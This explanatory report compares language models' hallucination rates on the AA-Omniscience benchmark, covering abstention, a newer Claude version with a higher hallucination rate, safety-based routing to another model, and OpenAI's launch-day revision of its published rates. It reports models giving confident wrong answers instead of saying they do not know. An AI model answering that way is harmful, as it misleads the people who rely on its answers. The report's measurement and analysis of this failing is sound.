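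Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. It ranks no higher than third by net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. On the benchmark's first version, Artificial Analysis recorded an even lower rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. That model must have abstained on nearly every question it couldn't answer, but it may still have answered few correctly.

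Newer models don't always abstain better. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Claude Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 on the first version's questions. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, but the hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%. Wrong answers increased from about 22% to 24% of all questions, which cancelled out the accuracy gain in the net score. The Fable scores also include some answers by another model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 in June, Anthropic's system passed about 8% of the tasks to Claude Opus 4.8 for safety reasons. These were mostly science questions, including some from AA-Omniscience.

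Companies' own figures are harder to interpret. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed its published hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra from 4.2% to 2% on the day it launched the model. OpenAI also lowered the rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%, and described the changes to its launch figures as fixes. The original and revised figures both show a large improvement from Sol to Astra. Neither set is comparable with AA-Omniscience rates, because a hallucination rate depends on the questions and the denominator used.

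These scores don't show how a company trained its model. A low error rate could come from rewarding abstention, supervised examples, a system prompt or a separate filter. In its announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits years of research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. That description is too general to show whether OpenAI used tree rollouts or rewarded the model for saying "I don't know".
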